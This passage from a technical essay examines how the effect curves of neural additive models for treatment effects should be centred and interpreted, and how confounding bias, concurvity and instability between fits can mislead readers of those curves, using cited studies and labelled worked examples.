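It isn't clear which of these Chen and colleagues did. They describe the plotted curve as the treated output minus the control output. Curves that are already differences need only one constant, the estimated ATE, but their constant makes the average prediction match "the observed baseline". Nobody observes an effect, so it has no observed baseline. Their formula for the predictions has no bias term, which is fine before centring because the networks' outputs still include the constants. How the curves are drawn probably doesn't affect the paper's estimates, which come from the difference between the two predictions.

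Wood explains in *Identifiability constraints*, a page of the manual for the R package mgcv, that smooth curves are generally identifiable only up to a constant, so the software makes each one sum to zero over the data. It also does this when each group has its own curve, so the manual advises adding the group itself as a further term. When treatment is the group, that term serves as the arm-specific bias. One example in mgcv's *Specifying generalized additive models* fits a curve for a reference group plus "difference" curves for the others. With two arms, these are the baseline curve and the effect curve. The spline model that Li and colleagues tested also has this structure, and its separate constant for treatment is an effect intercept.

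If the analyst codes the treatment as a number, 0 or 1, and multiplies a curve by it, mgcv normally leaves the curve uncentred, because the multiplication usually fixes the curve's height. This works with one covariate, and its curve then includes the ATE. But with two such curves, a constant can again be shifted from one to the other without changing their sum.

The formula of Caron and colleagues has no intercept for the baseline or the effect. In their simulation, the true effect is $3 + 0.8x_1^2$, so the ten effect networks must together produce the 3, and the formula doesn't determine how much each contributes. Yet the plotted curve for $x_1$ follows $0.8x_1^2$, without the 3. Perhaps the other networks produced it, or the code has a constant that the formula omits. Centring wouldn't give $0.8x_1^2$, because a centred curve averages zero and a square is never negative. If $x_1^2$ averaged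 1, for instance, the centred curve would be $0.8x_1^2 - 0.8$ and the effect intercept would be 3.8. The plot is good evidence that the method found the right shape, but it can't be evidence about the height.

They also apply the method to a trial in 2,139 HIV patients that compared one drug with a combination. The outcome is the change in the number of CD4 cells, a type of immune cell, after about 20 weeks. They plot effect curves with uncertainty bands for twelve covariates and conclude that most of them play a significant part in how the effect varies. That conclusion depends on whether a flat line would fit inside each band. Whether the band excludes zero doesn't matter, because the band around a flat curve at a height of 3 could exclude zero too.

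### An average over whom?

The analyst can centre the curves on any population $P$, not just the whole sample, by subtracting each curve's mean in $P$. The effect intercept then becomes the average estimated effect in $P$. The table shows four choices of $P$ for the drug study. It assumes that the treated patients are half women and have a mean severity of 4, and that another hospital's patients are 80% women and have a mean severity of 2.

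| Reference | Effect intercept | Curve of sex | Curve of severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole sample | 4 | $2x_1 - 1$ | $3 - x_2$ |
| Treated patients only | 3 | $2x_1 - 1$ | $4 - x_2$ |
| The other hospital | 5.6 | $2x_1 - 1.6$ | $2 - x_2$ |
| A man with a severity of 1 | 5 | $2x_1$ | $1 - x_2$ |

Every row adds up to $6 + 2x_1 - x_2$, so each patient's estimate is the same in every row. The curves only move up or down. For a patient with a severity of 3, the severity curve is at 0, 1, −1 or −2, depending on the row. If the reference isn't labelled on a chart, the reader can't tell which of these values it shows.

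The whole sample is the natural choice for centring the curves when explaining an ATE, because only then does the effect intercept equal the plug-in estimate. The curves must be centred over the same sample that is used to compute the estimate. Chen and colleagues divide the 747 children into three equal parts and centre the curves over the training part, about 249 children, so the effect intercept will generally differ a little from the plug-in estimate for all 747.

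When the treated patients are the reference, the intercept is the average effect among them. This suits someone who wants to know whether a programme helped the people it reached. The zero line then marks the average contribution among treated patients, who in this example are sicker than the untreated patients.

A hospital that wants to apply the result to its own patients can use those patients as the reference. Because the model has no interaction terms, the hospital needs only the separate distribution of each covariate, which it may be able to get from a routine statistical summary. For straight-line curves like these, the means are enough. The new intercept relies on the assumption that the effects themselves carry over to the hospital's patients.

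Using a single reference patient gives the zero line a concrete meaning, since every curve passes through zero at that patient's value. The severity curve $1 - x_2$ shows how much less a patient benefits than an otherwise identical one with a severity of 1. In mgcv, the analyst can set this up by specifying the point where a curve must be zero. According to Wood, constraints other than sum-to-zero make the confidence bands wider. The band has zero width at the reference point, and everywhere else it includes the error in the estimate at the reference point. If few patients had a severity of 1, the band would be wide everywhere else, even in ranges with plenty of data.

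Park and colleagues also mention the option of a uniform distribution, which weights every value in a covariate's range equally. For severity, this would put the zero at 5, the middle of the scale, although the average patient has a severity of 3. With the sexes still split evenly, the effect intercept would be 2. This is the average effect in a population where a severity of 9 is as common as a severity of 2, which few readers will want to know.

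### The same numbers as Shapley values

Caron and colleagues interpret their curves as Shapley values. In game theory, the Shapley value is a rule for dividing a team's score among its players. SHAP, a popular tool for explaining predictions, applies this rule to a model by treating the covariates as the players. It scores a team of covariates by fixing them at the values of the person in question and averaging the prediction over the possible values of the other covariates. A covariate's Shapley value is a weighted average of the change in score when it joins a team, taken over all the teams it could join.

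For a sum of curves, the averaging is unnecessary. Take the estimated effect as the prediction, and let $S$ be the covariates that already have the person's values. If the others are drawn independently of these, the score is

$$v(S) = \sum_{k \in S} d_k(x_k) + \sum_{k \notin S} \mathbb{E}[d_k(X_k)]$$

When covariate $j$ joins, only its own term changes, from $\mathbb{E}[d_j(X_j)]$ to $d_j(x_j)$. The score therefore changes by $d_j(x_j) - \mathbb{E}[d_j(X_j)]$, the value of the centred curve at $x_j$, whichever covariates joined before. For the woman with a severity of 1, the score starts at the ATE of 4. Sex adds 1 and severity adds 2 in either order, so the score goes to 5 and then 7 if sex joins first, or to 6 and then 7 if severity joins first.

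Park and colleagues state the result for independent covariates, and *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (2026) gives the same condition for models that also contain interactions. Real covariates are rarely independent, and whether this matters depends on the version of SHAP. Interventional SHAP draws the remaining covariates without regard to the values already set. In *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (2022), Bordt and von Luxburg prove that this version recovers the curves of an additive model however the covariates depend on each other. Observational SHAP draws the remaining covariates from people who share the values already set, and it recovers the curves only if the covariates are independent.

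Suppose three-quarters of the women in the drug study have a severity of 4 and the rest have 2, while the proportions are reversed for men. The mean severity is still 3. A woman with a severity of 4 has an estimated effect of 4, equal to the ATE, because her sex adds 1 and her severity subtracts 1. These contributions are the heights of the centred curves and also her interventional Shapley values. Her observational Shapley values are 0.5 for sex and −0.5 for severity. They differ because three-quarters of patients with a severity of 4 are women, so the average effect among those patients is 3.5, rather than the 3 obtained by adding only the severity curve to the ATE. The observational value for severity therefore includes part of the contribution the model assigns to sex, and the value for sex includes part of the contribution it assigns to severity.

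Bordt and von Luxburg also tested this with Kernel SHAP, a standard program that approximates the interventional version. They fitted an additive model to survey data, and the program's values for one covariate lay almost exactly on the model's own curve. A hospital that already uses SHAP could run the same check on a NAM's effect curves. Agreement would confirm that the curves are correctly centred, but it wouldn't make the estimated effect more believable, since both methods describe the same fitted model.

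The curves of an additive model also take much less computation than Shapley values do in general. Herren, Hahn and Alcantara (2022) point out in *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* that exact Shapley values for $p$ covariates generally require $2^p$ averages, which is over 33 million for 25 covariates. Without interactions, $2p$ averages are enough, or 50. They stress that the values also depend on the baseline, which can be a single person or a whole distribution. Choosing this baseline is the same as choosing the reference for centring. A single baseline patient gives the last row of the table above, and the treated patients as a background distribution give the second row.

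A person's Shapley values add up to their prediction minus the baseline's average prediction, whatever the baseline. When the prediction is a treatment effect and the baseline is the whole sample, the sum is the person's CATE minus the ATE. The drug's average effect of 4 points is the score before any covariate is included, so the Shapley rule doesn't attribute it to sex or severity.

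## What can the plots reveal about what the model has learned, and what stays hidden?

With centred curves and an effect intercept, a reader can compare what the model has learned with what people already know about the treatment. Researchers have made such comparisons with some care for models that predict outcomes, but for models that estimate effects they have mostly published the curves with little comment.

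### Curves for infants and for smokers

Chen and colleagues drew one panel for each of several selected covariates in the infant data. They say that readers can see the contributions of covariates such as birth weight, birth height and the neonatal health index in the figure. But they don't interpret any single curve, so a reader sees the format of the explanation without learning whether the services helped lighter babies more than heavier ones.

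A medical interpretation would have been a mistake anyway, because only the covariates in this dataset are real. The outcomes come from a simulation that the statistician Jennifer Hill published in 2011. In the version that *Causal-EPIG* (2025) describes, the coefficient of each covariate is drawn at random from 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, with a 60% chance of 0. Whether birth weight modifies the simulated effect therefore depends on chance, and a paediatrician's knowledge doesn't help in judging the curve. One could instead compare the curves with the true effects, which the simulation provides for every child, although in this version those effects aren't a sum of single-covariate curves.

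The dataset is also small for this purpose, with 139 treated children and 608 controls. The third that Chen and colleagues use for training would contain about 46 treated children, and those 46 alone would determine the treated side of every panel. Nineteen of the 25 covariates are binary, so only six panels contain an actual curve.

In the version published in 2023, Chen and colleagues added a study of how smoking affects blood cadmium levels, using real outcomes from NHANES, a national health survey in the United States. Cadmium is a toxic metal, and cigarettes are a major source of it, according to *Smoking and passive smoking increases mortality through mediation effect of cadmium exposure*.

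This is a good case for checking a model, because smoking should raise everyone's cadmium. A reader can't check that by looking for curves below zero, since every centred curve that isn't flat goes below zero somewhere. But the lowest effect that the model can give anyone within the plotted ranges is easy to calculate:

$$\hat\tau + \sum_{j=1}^{p} \min_{x_j} \tilde d_j(x_j)$$

If the effect intercept were 0.8 micrograms per litre and the lowest points of three curves were −0.2, −0.3 and −0.1, the sum would be 0.2, and the model would pass the check. A negative sum would mean that the model estimates that smoking lowers cadmium for some combination of covariate values. The next step would then be to check whether anyone in the survey has that combination.

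### A simulation with a known answer

The best evidence that an effect curve can recover the true effect comes from the simulation by Caron and colleagues, in which that effect is $3 + 0.8x_1^2$. The first covariate also raises the chance of treatment and the untreated outcome, so it is a confounder as well as an effect modifier. They repeated the simulation 100 times, training each method on 70% of the 2,000 people and measuring the root mean squared difference between the estimated and true CATE on the rest.

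| Method | Error in the CATE |
|---|---|
| Causal forest (decision trees built to estimate effects) | 1.49 |
| One network with the treatment as an extra input | 1.08 |
| Two unrelated networks, one per arm | 1.07 |
| One NAM shared by baseline and effect | 0.79 |
| One unrestricted network shared by baseline and effect | 0.71 |
| Separate unrestricted networks for baseline and effect | 0.36 |
| Separate NAMs for baseline and effect | 0.33 |

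Judging these numbers requires knowing how much the true effect varies. If $x_1$ has a standard normal distribution, the true effects have a standard deviation of about 1.13, so a model with ten flat curves that predicted the correct ATE for everybody would have an error of 1.13. The one-network and two-network methods barely beat that, and the causal forest does worse, which is odd enough that I would suspect its settings.

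The error combines mistakes in the average effect with mistakes in the centred curves. An estimate that was 0.33 too high for everybody would have an error of 0.33 even if all its centred curves were perfect.

Caron and colleagues plot only the curve of $x_1$, which has about the right shape. The other nine should be flat, and it would be useful to know how often they aren't, so that a doctor who sees a sloped curve can judge how likely the slope is to be real. The covariates are also only weakly correlated (0.2 at most), which makes it easy to tell which one matters.

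A harder test of this kind exists for causal forests. *Explaining Heterogeneous Treatment Effects with Causal Forests and the Hoeffding Functional Decomposition* (Patinier, Bénard and Törnqvist, 2026) splits a forest's estimated effects into a part for each covariate and each pair of covariates. One simulation had 10,000 people and 20 covariates with correlations of 0.5, and only two of the covariates modified the effect. The parts for the other 18 had a combined variance only 3% as large as that of the parts for the two real modifiers.

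Another of their simulations had eight covariates and a true effect whose variance was about 1% of the outcome's. Together, the parts explained 96% of the variance in the forest's estimates but only about 40% of the variance in the true effects, because the forest itself did no better. Plots of the parts would therefore describe the forest accurately, even though it had missed most of the variation in the true effects.

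### Twelve curves from an HIV trial

Caron and colleagues drew effect curves for ACTG-175, an HIV trial in which the drug combination was randomly assigned, so confounding isn't a concern. Of the twelve covariates, only age, weight and days of earlier antiretroviral treatment are numeric. The rest are yes-or-no items such as sex, haemophilia, intravenous drug use and use of the drug zidovudine in the previous 30 days.

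Caron and colleagues conclude only that most of the covariates matter and don't discuss which patients gained more from the combination. Four of the covariates describe earlier treatment with HIV drugs, so it may be hard to attribute a shared pattern to any one of them. Without the nine flat curves from the simulation, readers can't tell whether most of the covariates do matter or the method tends to make them look as if they do.

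### Two audits of prediction models

The standard example of what a plot can catch predates NAMs and concerns predicted deaths instead of treatment effects. In the mid-1990s, a large American project trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit the high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate, but a program that learned readable rules from the same data produced the rule that a history of asthma lowers the risk of death.

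According to the AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the project's doctors thought the lower death rate among pneumonia patients with asthma was probably a true pattern in the data. Caruana, Lou and colleagues explain in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015) that hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the care was so effective that they died less often than other patients. A model that used this pattern to send asthmatics home would have put them in danger. The team could have fixed the asthma problem in the neural networks, but nobody could see what else the networks had learned, so the project used logistic regression instead.

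Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted an additive model with a few pairwise terms to data on 14,199 of these patients. The asthma effect was visible in its own panel, where an expert could delete or redraw it. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower the risk, and Caruana and colleagues suspect the same cause. The heart-rate panel was strangely flat from 40 to 120 beats per minute. No patient had a recorded value in that range, because whoever compiled the data had entered normal heart rates as 0 for 91% of the patients.

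*Supplementary Material for Neural Additive Models* describes a similar review with doctors of a model of deaths in intensive care. One panel showed a lower risk for patients with AIDS. The doctors thought this was probably correct, since AIDS is more treatable than most of the conditions that bring people to intensive care. Another panel, for a measure of how well oxygen passes from the lungs into the blood, had a sudden drop at 332. Most patients never had this measurement, so the analysts had given them the mean, 332. Doctors often skip the test for patients who seem healthy, so the risk at 332 fell towards that of healthy patients. The panel for systolic blood pressure had small jumps at 175, 200 and 225, probably because doctors start more aggressive treatment at those levels.

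The asthma and AIDS panels look much the same, since in both a serious illness lowers the predicted risk. The curves can't show that one of these patterns is dangerous to act on, because that depends on medical knowledge and on how the model is used. In *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) considers the pneumonia model good for health insurers but in need of repair before anyone uses it for treatment decisions. An insurer wants to know how many patients will die under the care they actually get, so the asthma pattern is correct for that purpose.

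Many of the explanations for the curves' shapes are also guesses. Caruana and colleagues suggest that a jump in pneumonia risk at age 67 might come from retirement, and they can't say whether another at 86 reflects how doctors treat very old patients or is an artefact of the model. The plots are useful for finding such questions, but answering them requires other evidence.

### What an effect curve would expose

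An expert could look for the same faults in effect curves. A sudden jump would be one warning sign. Suppose that hospitals gave every baby under 1,500 g extra follow-up outside the infant programme. Untreated babies below that weight would do better, so the effect curve would jump upwards at 1,500 g. The jump would be real, but it would come from the hospitals' rule, so we shouldn't expect it in regions without that rule.

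A curve can also slope in the opposite direction from what an expert would expect. Cadmium stays in the body for years, so smoking would be expected to make a bigger difference at 60 than at 25. If the effect curve for age fell steadily, an expert would want to know why before trusting the estimate. The reason might be harmless, such as older smokers in the survey smoking less, or it might be an error in the data.

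A third fault is reliance on a proxy, a covariate that stands in for something else. Patinier and colleagues applied their method to the smoking survey from Hernán and Robins's textbook. The textbook's regression let the effect of quitting on weight vary only with cigarettes per day. In the causal forest, cigarettes per day accounts for 8% of the variance in the estimated effect, while starting weight accounts for 51% and height for 10%.

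It isn't obvious why tall people should respond differently to quitting. A plausible explanation is that height and weight together stand in for how overweight a person was. Patinier and colleagues warn that their method needs large samples and gives no measure of uncertainty, so small datasets can produce spurious findings. This survey has fewer than 2,000 smokers, so the height result could easily be spurious.

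Even a correct curve can mislead readers about how much a covariate matters. Patinier and colleagues also analysed a survey experiment that asked a random half of the respondents whether the country spends too much on "welfare" and the other half whether it spends too much on "assistance to the poor". The share who said yes was 48% with the first wording and 11% with the second, an average effect of −37 percentage points. The effect differs by only about 5 points between conservatives and liberals, yet political views account for 52% of the variance in the estimated effect. Political views would therefore dominate a page of centred curves, even though the wording has a large effect on both groups.

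### A bias that no curve shows

The effect intercept can also be badly wrong while every centred curve is right. Let $b(x)$ be the difference in mean untreated outcome between treated and untreated people who have the same covariates $x$. If there is no unmeasured confounding, $b(x)$ is zero. Otherwise, a model that fits both arms perfectly will estimate

$$\hat\tau(x) = \tau(x) + b(x)$$

provided that the treatment works equally well, on average, for treated and untreated people with the same covariates. Now suppose the bias is the same for everyone, so that $b(x) = b$. The average estimate is then $\hat\tau = \tau + b$, and subtracting it gives

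$$\hat\tau(x) - \hat\tau = \big(\tau(x) + b\big) - \big(\tau + b\big) = \tau(x) - \tau$$

The left side is the sum of the centred curves, and $b$ has disappeared from it. The whole bias is in the effect intercept.

In the invented drug study, the estimated effect was $6 + 2x_1 - x_2$, where $x_1$ is 1 for women and $x_2$ is severity. Suppose non-smokers score 10 points higher than smokers with or without the drug, and nobody recorded who smoked. At every combination of sex and severity, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients are non-smokers. The bias is then $10 \times (0.7 - 0.2) = 5$ points for everybody.

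| | Estimated | True |
|---|---|---|
| Effect intercept (ATE) | 4 | −1 |
| Centred curve of sex | $2x_1 - 1$ | $2x_1 - 1$ |
| Centred curve of severity | $3 - x_2$ | $3 - x_2$ |
| Effect for a woman with a severity of 1 | 7 | 2 |
| Effect for a man with a severity of 5 | 1 | −4 |

The drug does harm on average, but its curves are identical to those of a drug that helps. The curves have no flaw for a doctor to find. An ensemble's curves wouldn't reveal the problem by spreading apart, since every model learns from the same confounded data. Data from more patients would make the estimate of 4 more precise without correcting it.

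Something similar could happen in the cadmium study. If smokers are more likely to have jobs that expose them to metals, and the analysis doesn't adjust for occupation, it will attribute the extra cadmium from work to smoking. The estimate would still have the expected sign, and the curves could still look sensible.

A bias that is exactly constant must be rare, and Chen and colleagues accept that an assumption of additive hidden bias fails in most real cases. A bias that varies changes the curves, but the change may be hard to notice. Suppose the gap in the share of non-smokers is zero at a severity of 1 and grows by 10 percentage points with each further point of severity. The bias is then $x_2 - 1$, and the true effect is $7 + 2x_1 - 2x_2$. The true benefit falls by 2 points for each point of severity, but the chart shows a fall of 1. A doctor would probably expect the benefit to fall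 with severity, so the chart would not look wrong.

### Errors that cancel between the arms

Other errors disappear when one arm's curve is subtracted from the other's. If the fitted curves in both arms contain the same error $e_j(x_j)$, then

$$\big(q_j(x_j, 1) + e_j(x_j)\big) - \big(q_j(x_j, 0) + e_j(x_j)\big) = d_j(x_j)$$

Suppose the pneumonia data were used to compare two antibiotics, with recovery scores as the outcome. Patients with asthma go to intensive care whichever antibiotic they get, so they score 6 points higher in both arms. If the antibiotics differ by the same amount in patients with and without asthma, the effect panel for asthma is flat and doesn't show the pattern that made the neural networks too risky to use in the 1990s.

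This would not harm the comparison of the antibiotics. It would be dangerous, though, if somebody also used the model's two predictions for each patient, for instance to decide who can safely recover at home. The baseline curve $q_j(x_j, 0)$ would show the 6 points immediately.

Faults in the data can also cancel when one arm's curve is subtracted from the other's. If the oxygen measurement is missing equally often in both arms, and for the same reasons, filling in the mean produces the same drop at 332 in both curves and little or nothing in their difference. In the heart-rate example, the effect curve might run smoothly from 40 to 120 even with no patients in that range. An analyst who saw only the effect curves could miss both problems. Poor recording also makes it harder to adjust for a covariate properly, which can bias the estimated effect.

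Each effect curve should therefore appear next to its baseline curve. This takes little extra work, because the model has already learned both. The baseline also gives a sense of scale, since a 2-point variation in the effect is more notable when untreated scores vary by 5 points than when they vary by 50. But the baseline curves wouldn't have revealed the confounding in the drug study. Non-smokers are 20% of the untreated patients at every combination of sex and severity, so they raise all the untreated means by the same 2 points, and centring removes that shift too.

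## Would another fit give the same curves?

A second team could fit the same kind of NAM to the same patients, centre its curves in the same way, and still get different curves. Training starts from random parameters, and several curve shapes can fit a small sample about equally well. Also, when two covariates carry nearly the same information, the data don't determine how to divide the effect between them.

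### Two covariates with the same information

We can add a third covariate to the invented drug study, a nurse's severity rating $x_3$ that almost always equals the doctor's severity score $x_2$. The centred effect curve of severity was $3 - x_2$. Here are three ways to divide it between the two ratings.

| | Doctor's score | Nurse's rating | Sum if both are $s$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First fit | $3 - x_2$ | $0$ | $3 - s$ |
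| Second fit | $0$ | $3 - x_3$ | $3 - s$ |
| Third fit | $6 - 2x_2$ | $x_3 - 3$ | $3 - s$ |

The three fits give the same prediction for every patient whose two ratings match, but their curves differ. In the first chart the nurse's rating is irrelevant, in the second only the nurse's rating matters, and in the third a higher rating from the nurse goes with a larger benefit. For a rare patient with a 3 from the doctor and a 7 from the nurse, the two curves add up to 0 in the first fit, −4 in the second and 4 in the third.

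This is concurvity. Zhang and colleagues define it as the case where some function of one covariate nearly equals a sum of functions of the others:

$$h_i(x_i) \approx \sum_{j \neq i} h_j(x_j)$$

One can then add any multiple $\Delta$ of $h_i$ to the curve of covariate $i$ and take the same multiple of the other functions away from the other curves:

$$\sum_{j} d_j(x_j) \approx \big(d_i(x_i) + \Delta h_i(x_i)\big) + \sum_{j \neq i} \big(d_j(x_j) - \Delta h_j(x_j)\big)$$

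In the example, $h_2 = 3 - x_2$ and $h_3 = 3 - x_3$. Starting from the first fit, $\Delta = -1$ gives the second fit and $\Delta = 1$ gives the third.

Centring doesn't help because it only fixes a constant in each curve. Here the fits differ by a whole function moved from one curve to another, and that function already averages zero, so all three fits meet the sum-to-zero condition. Park and colleagues cite an earlier theorem that centred curves are unique, but the theorem requires comparing two models at every combination of values, including a 1 from the doctor with a 9 from the nurse. If no such patient exists, we can't use the data to tell the models apart. The ATE is safer than the curves because it averages over actual patients, and it is about 4 in all three fits.

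A table of correlations between covariates can fail to show concurvity. *Curve Your Enthusiasm* (Siems, Ripken and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a normally distributed covariate $Z$ and its absolute value $|Z|$. The two are uncorrelated, but a NAM can compute $|Z|$ from $Z$, so it can fit an effect of $|Z|$ with either covariate. Zhang and colleagues point out that more flexible shape functions therefore make concurvity worse.

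In *Improving Neural Additive Models with Bayesian Principles*, Bouchiat, Immer and colleagues (2023) trained a Bayesian NAM to predict deaths in intensive care from the records of 14,960 patients. Two of the blood measurements, bicarbonate and the anion gap, depend on each other linearly, and doctors use both to detect too much acid in the blood. Of these two, the model linked only the anion gap to the risk of death and gave bicarbonate a flat curve. This doesn't make the predictions worse, but a doctor who looked only at the bicarbonate curve could conclude that bicarbonate is unrelated to the risk of death.

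### Nearly equal errors from different covariates

Zhang and colleagues show how little the prediction error can say about which covariates matter. They borrow a simulated system with seven covariates, of which the first three are independent and uniform between 0 and 1:

$$
\begin{aligned}
X_4 &= X_2^3 + X_3^2 + \text{noise}, & X_5 &= X_3^2 + \text{noise}, \\
X_6 &= X_2^2 + X_4^2 + \text{noise}, & X_7 &= X_1 X_2 + \text{noise}, \\
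Y &= 2X_1^2 + X_5^3 + 2\sin(X_6) + \text{noise}
\end{aligned}
$$

Only $X_1$, $X_5$ and $X_6$ enter the formula for $Y$. But the noise in the covariates has a standard deviation of 0.05, compared with 0.5 for the noise in $Y$, so $X_5$ is nearly $X_3^2$, and a NAM without $X_5$ can use $X_3^6$ in place of $X_5^3$. NAMs were fitted to three sets of covariates, with five random seeds each.

| Covariates in the model | Test error (standard deviation over seeds) |
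|---|---|
| All seven | 0.5205 (0.0096) |
| $X_1, X_5, X_6$ | 0.5281 (0.0123) |
| $X_1, X_3, X_6$ | 0.5387 (0.0092) |

Even a perfect model would have an error of about 0.5 because of the noise in $Y$. The error with the "right" three covariates was 0.0106 lower than with the "wrong" three, which is about as much as the error varies from seed to seed, and the model with four unnecessary covariates had the lowest error. An analyst who chose by test error would therefore have little reason to prefer the model in the second row to the one in the third, even though one has a curve for $X_5$ but not $X_3$ and the other has a curve for $X_3$ but not $X_5$.

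Zhang and colleagues think that one reproducible model may be enough for automating a decision, but that someone who wants insight into the data shouldn't rely on a single set of covariates. They suggest showing experts several models with nearly equal errors. A doctor, for example, could get two pages of effect curves instead of one, with a note on which panels differ.

### A penalty on correlated curves

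Siems and colleagues try to prevent the problem during training. They add a penalty to the prediction error, namely the average absolute correlation between pairs of curves:

$$R_\perp = \frac{2}{p(p-1)} \sum_{i<j} \big|\mathrm{Corr}\big(f_i(X_i), f_j(X_j)\big)\big|$$

A constant $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. In the third fit above, the doctor's curve falls as the nurse's rises, so their correlation is close to −1 and the penalty is nearly at its maximum. The first two fits have no penalty because one of the two curves is flat in each.

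Siems and colleagues trained 60 networks with the penalty and 60 without it on the California house prices. The penalty reduced the average correlation from about 0.2 to 0.05 and raised the typical error by about 10%. Without the penalty, the curves for population and number of households largely cancelled each other. The penalty made both nearly flat but hardly changed the curve for median income, which is mostly uncorrelated with the rest.

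The importance of each covariate (how far its curve typically lies from its own mean) also varied less between networks. But for strongly correlated pairs such as latitude and longitude, the importances fell into two clusters, because the penalty pushes each network to rely more on one covariate of the pair. When two covariates are identical, which one the network relies on is arbitrary. It is not always arbitrary when they differ: in a simulation where the covariates had a correlation of 0.9 and only one mattered, the networks relied on the correct one more often.

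Siems and colleagues also ran the seven-covariate system with 20 random starts. Without the penalty, $X_5$ ranked fifth in importance, behind $X_4$ and $X_2$, which don't enter the formula for $Y$. With the penalty, $X_1$, $X_6$ and $X_5$ came first, and the share of variance explained fell only from 80.8% to 79.3%. They count this as identifying the right three, but $X_2$ still had an importance of 0.070, not far below the 0.088 of $X_5$. The standard L1 penalty, which shrinks unneeded curves, gave $X_2$ zero importance at about the same accuracy, but left the average correlation at 0.21.

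Zhang and colleagues object that uncorrelated curves can still depend on each other. They simulated two covariates with a correlation of 0.9 and the outcome $\min(x_1, x_2) - 0.1x_1 - 0.1x_2$. As they raised $\lambda$, the two fitted curves became less correlated but kept a clear nonlinear relationship, so a reader still couldn't tell what each covariate contributed. They propose a penalty based on a measure that also detects nonlinear dependence.

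There is a fair reply. The penalty is meant to stop curves from cancelling, and for that, zero correlation is enough. If all pairs of curves are uncorrelated, the variance of their sum equals the sum of their variances:

$$\mathrm{Var}\Big(\sum_j g_j\Big) = \sum_j \mathrm{Var}(g_j)$$

The curves can therefore add up to a constant only if each is constant. Siems and colleagues prove a result of this kind and note in their appendix that decorrelated curves can remain dependent. The test case is also hard for any NAM, because $\min(x_1, x_2)$ is not a sum of single-covariate curves, so no correct curves exist for the penalty to recover.

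The proof doesn't show that the curves are unique, though. Suppose two covariates are copies of each other, both equal to $x$, with mean 0 and variance 1, and their curves must add up to $x$. Take any other function $v(x)$ with mean 0 and variance 1. The curves $(x + v)/2$ and $(x - v)/2$ have the right sum, and their covariance is

$$\tfrac{1}{4}\big(\mathrm{Var}(x) - \mathrm{Var}(v)\big) = 0$$

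Setting $v = x$ gives everything to the first covariate, and setting $v = -x$ gives everything to the second. A U-shaped $v$ gives two bent curves. The penalty is zero in all three cases, so the objection is right that zero correlation doesn't determine a unique explanation.

The penalty can also remove a real pattern. If the benefit of the infant services truly fell with both birth weight and length of pregnancy, the two correct curves would be correlated, because babies born earlier are usually lighter. The penalty would push the model to flatten one of them.

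For treatment effects, one would have to compute the penalty on the effect curves $d_j$. Decorrelating the curves within each arm is not enough, because the covariance of two effect curves also includes the covariance between one covariate's treated curve and the other's control curve. Another difficulty is that correlation does not depend on the curves' size, so two nearly flat effect curves that differ from zero only by noise could incur as large a penalty as two steep ones.

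### Measuring stability

Park and colleagues measure directly how much curves change between fits. They draw ten random training samples, fit the model to each, and compare the ten versions of a curve at $n$ fixed inputs:

$$\mathrm{SC}(f) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{10} \big(f^{k}(x_i) - \bar f(x_i)\big)^2}{\sum_{k=1}^{10} f^{k}(x_i)^2}$$

Here $f^k$ is the curve from the $k$-th fit and $\bar f$ is the average of the ten curves. The score is 0 if all ten curves are the same and 1 if they average to zero at every input. A single overall score for the model combines the scores of all its curves.

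On the California house prices, a NAM scored 0.045 and the paper's own network, which meets the sum-to-zero condition by construction, scored 0.012. The network also scored lower than the NAM on the other eight datasets in the main comparison. Its typical error on the house prices was lower too, at 0.614 against 0.659 for the NAM.

The score depends on a curve's height, so it matters whether the NAM's curves were centred before scoring. Suppose that at some input five fits give 1 and the other five give 3. The score is $10/50 = 0.2$. Adding 8 to every curve gives 9 and 11, and the score drops to $10/1010$, or about 0.01, although the fits disagree as much as before. Arbitrary constants that differ between fits instead make a curve look less stable than its shape is. The paper doesn't mention centring the NAM's curves for the main comparison, so the ratio of 0.045 to 0.012 may partly reflect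 constants that centring would have removed.

Two further experiments suggest that constants are only part of the explanation. When Park and colleagues removed the sum-to-zero condition from their own network, its score on the house prices rose by a factor of 1.5, whereas the NAM's score was 3.75 times the network's original score. They also centred NAMs after training, but only those with terms for pairs of covariates. The latitude curve still scored 0.067, compared with 0.006 for their network with pair terms. They conclude that the networks inside a NAM are unstable. They did not run the test most relevant to effect curves, which is to centre a NAM without pair terms after training and then score it.

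Under concurvity, a method with a low score can also still divide the effect between covariates arbitrarily. For example, a method that always assigned the whole effect to the doctor's score and none to the nurse's rating would be perfectly stable.

### Instability between the arms

An effect curve is the difference between two fitted curves, so concurvity can create effect modifiers that don't exist. Suppose the infant services raise every child's score by 7 points. Birth weight and length of pregnancy are nearly interchangeable, so let $s$ be a child's position on either scale in standard deviations, and suppose scores rise by $2s$ points. If the treated fit happens to use birth weight and the control fit length of pregnancy, the effect curve is $2s$ for birth weight and $-2s$ for length of pregnancy. Both covariates then look like effect modifiers, although the effect is 7 points for every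 child.

| | Birth weight | Length of pregnancy |
|---|---|---|
| Curve with services | $2s$ | $0$ |
| Curve without services | $0$ | $2s$ |
| **Effect curve** | $2s$ | $-2s$ |

Both arms predict well, but the chart shows a benefit that rises steeply with birth weight and falls steeply with length of pregnancy, even though the true benefit is the same for everyone. Shared layers make such a mismatch less likely, because each covariate's two outputs come from the same intermediate number. Caron and colleagues' design learns the effect curves directly, so it would have to learn two non-zero curves for almost no gain in accuracy, which even a mild penalty on large parameters would discourage. In either design, an analyst can add the values of the two effect curves for each child in the data. If the sums are all close to zero, the slopes are probably an artefact.

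Ordinary sampling error is also larger in effect curves than in prediction curves. The variance of $d_j$ depends on both arm curves and their covariance, so $d_j$ is imprecise when the treated curve is, even if the control curve is precise. The infant data have 139 treated children and 608 controls. In a simple comparison of two means with equally noisy outcomes, the treated arm would contribute 81% of the variance, since $(1/139)/(1/139 + 1/608) \approx 0.81$.

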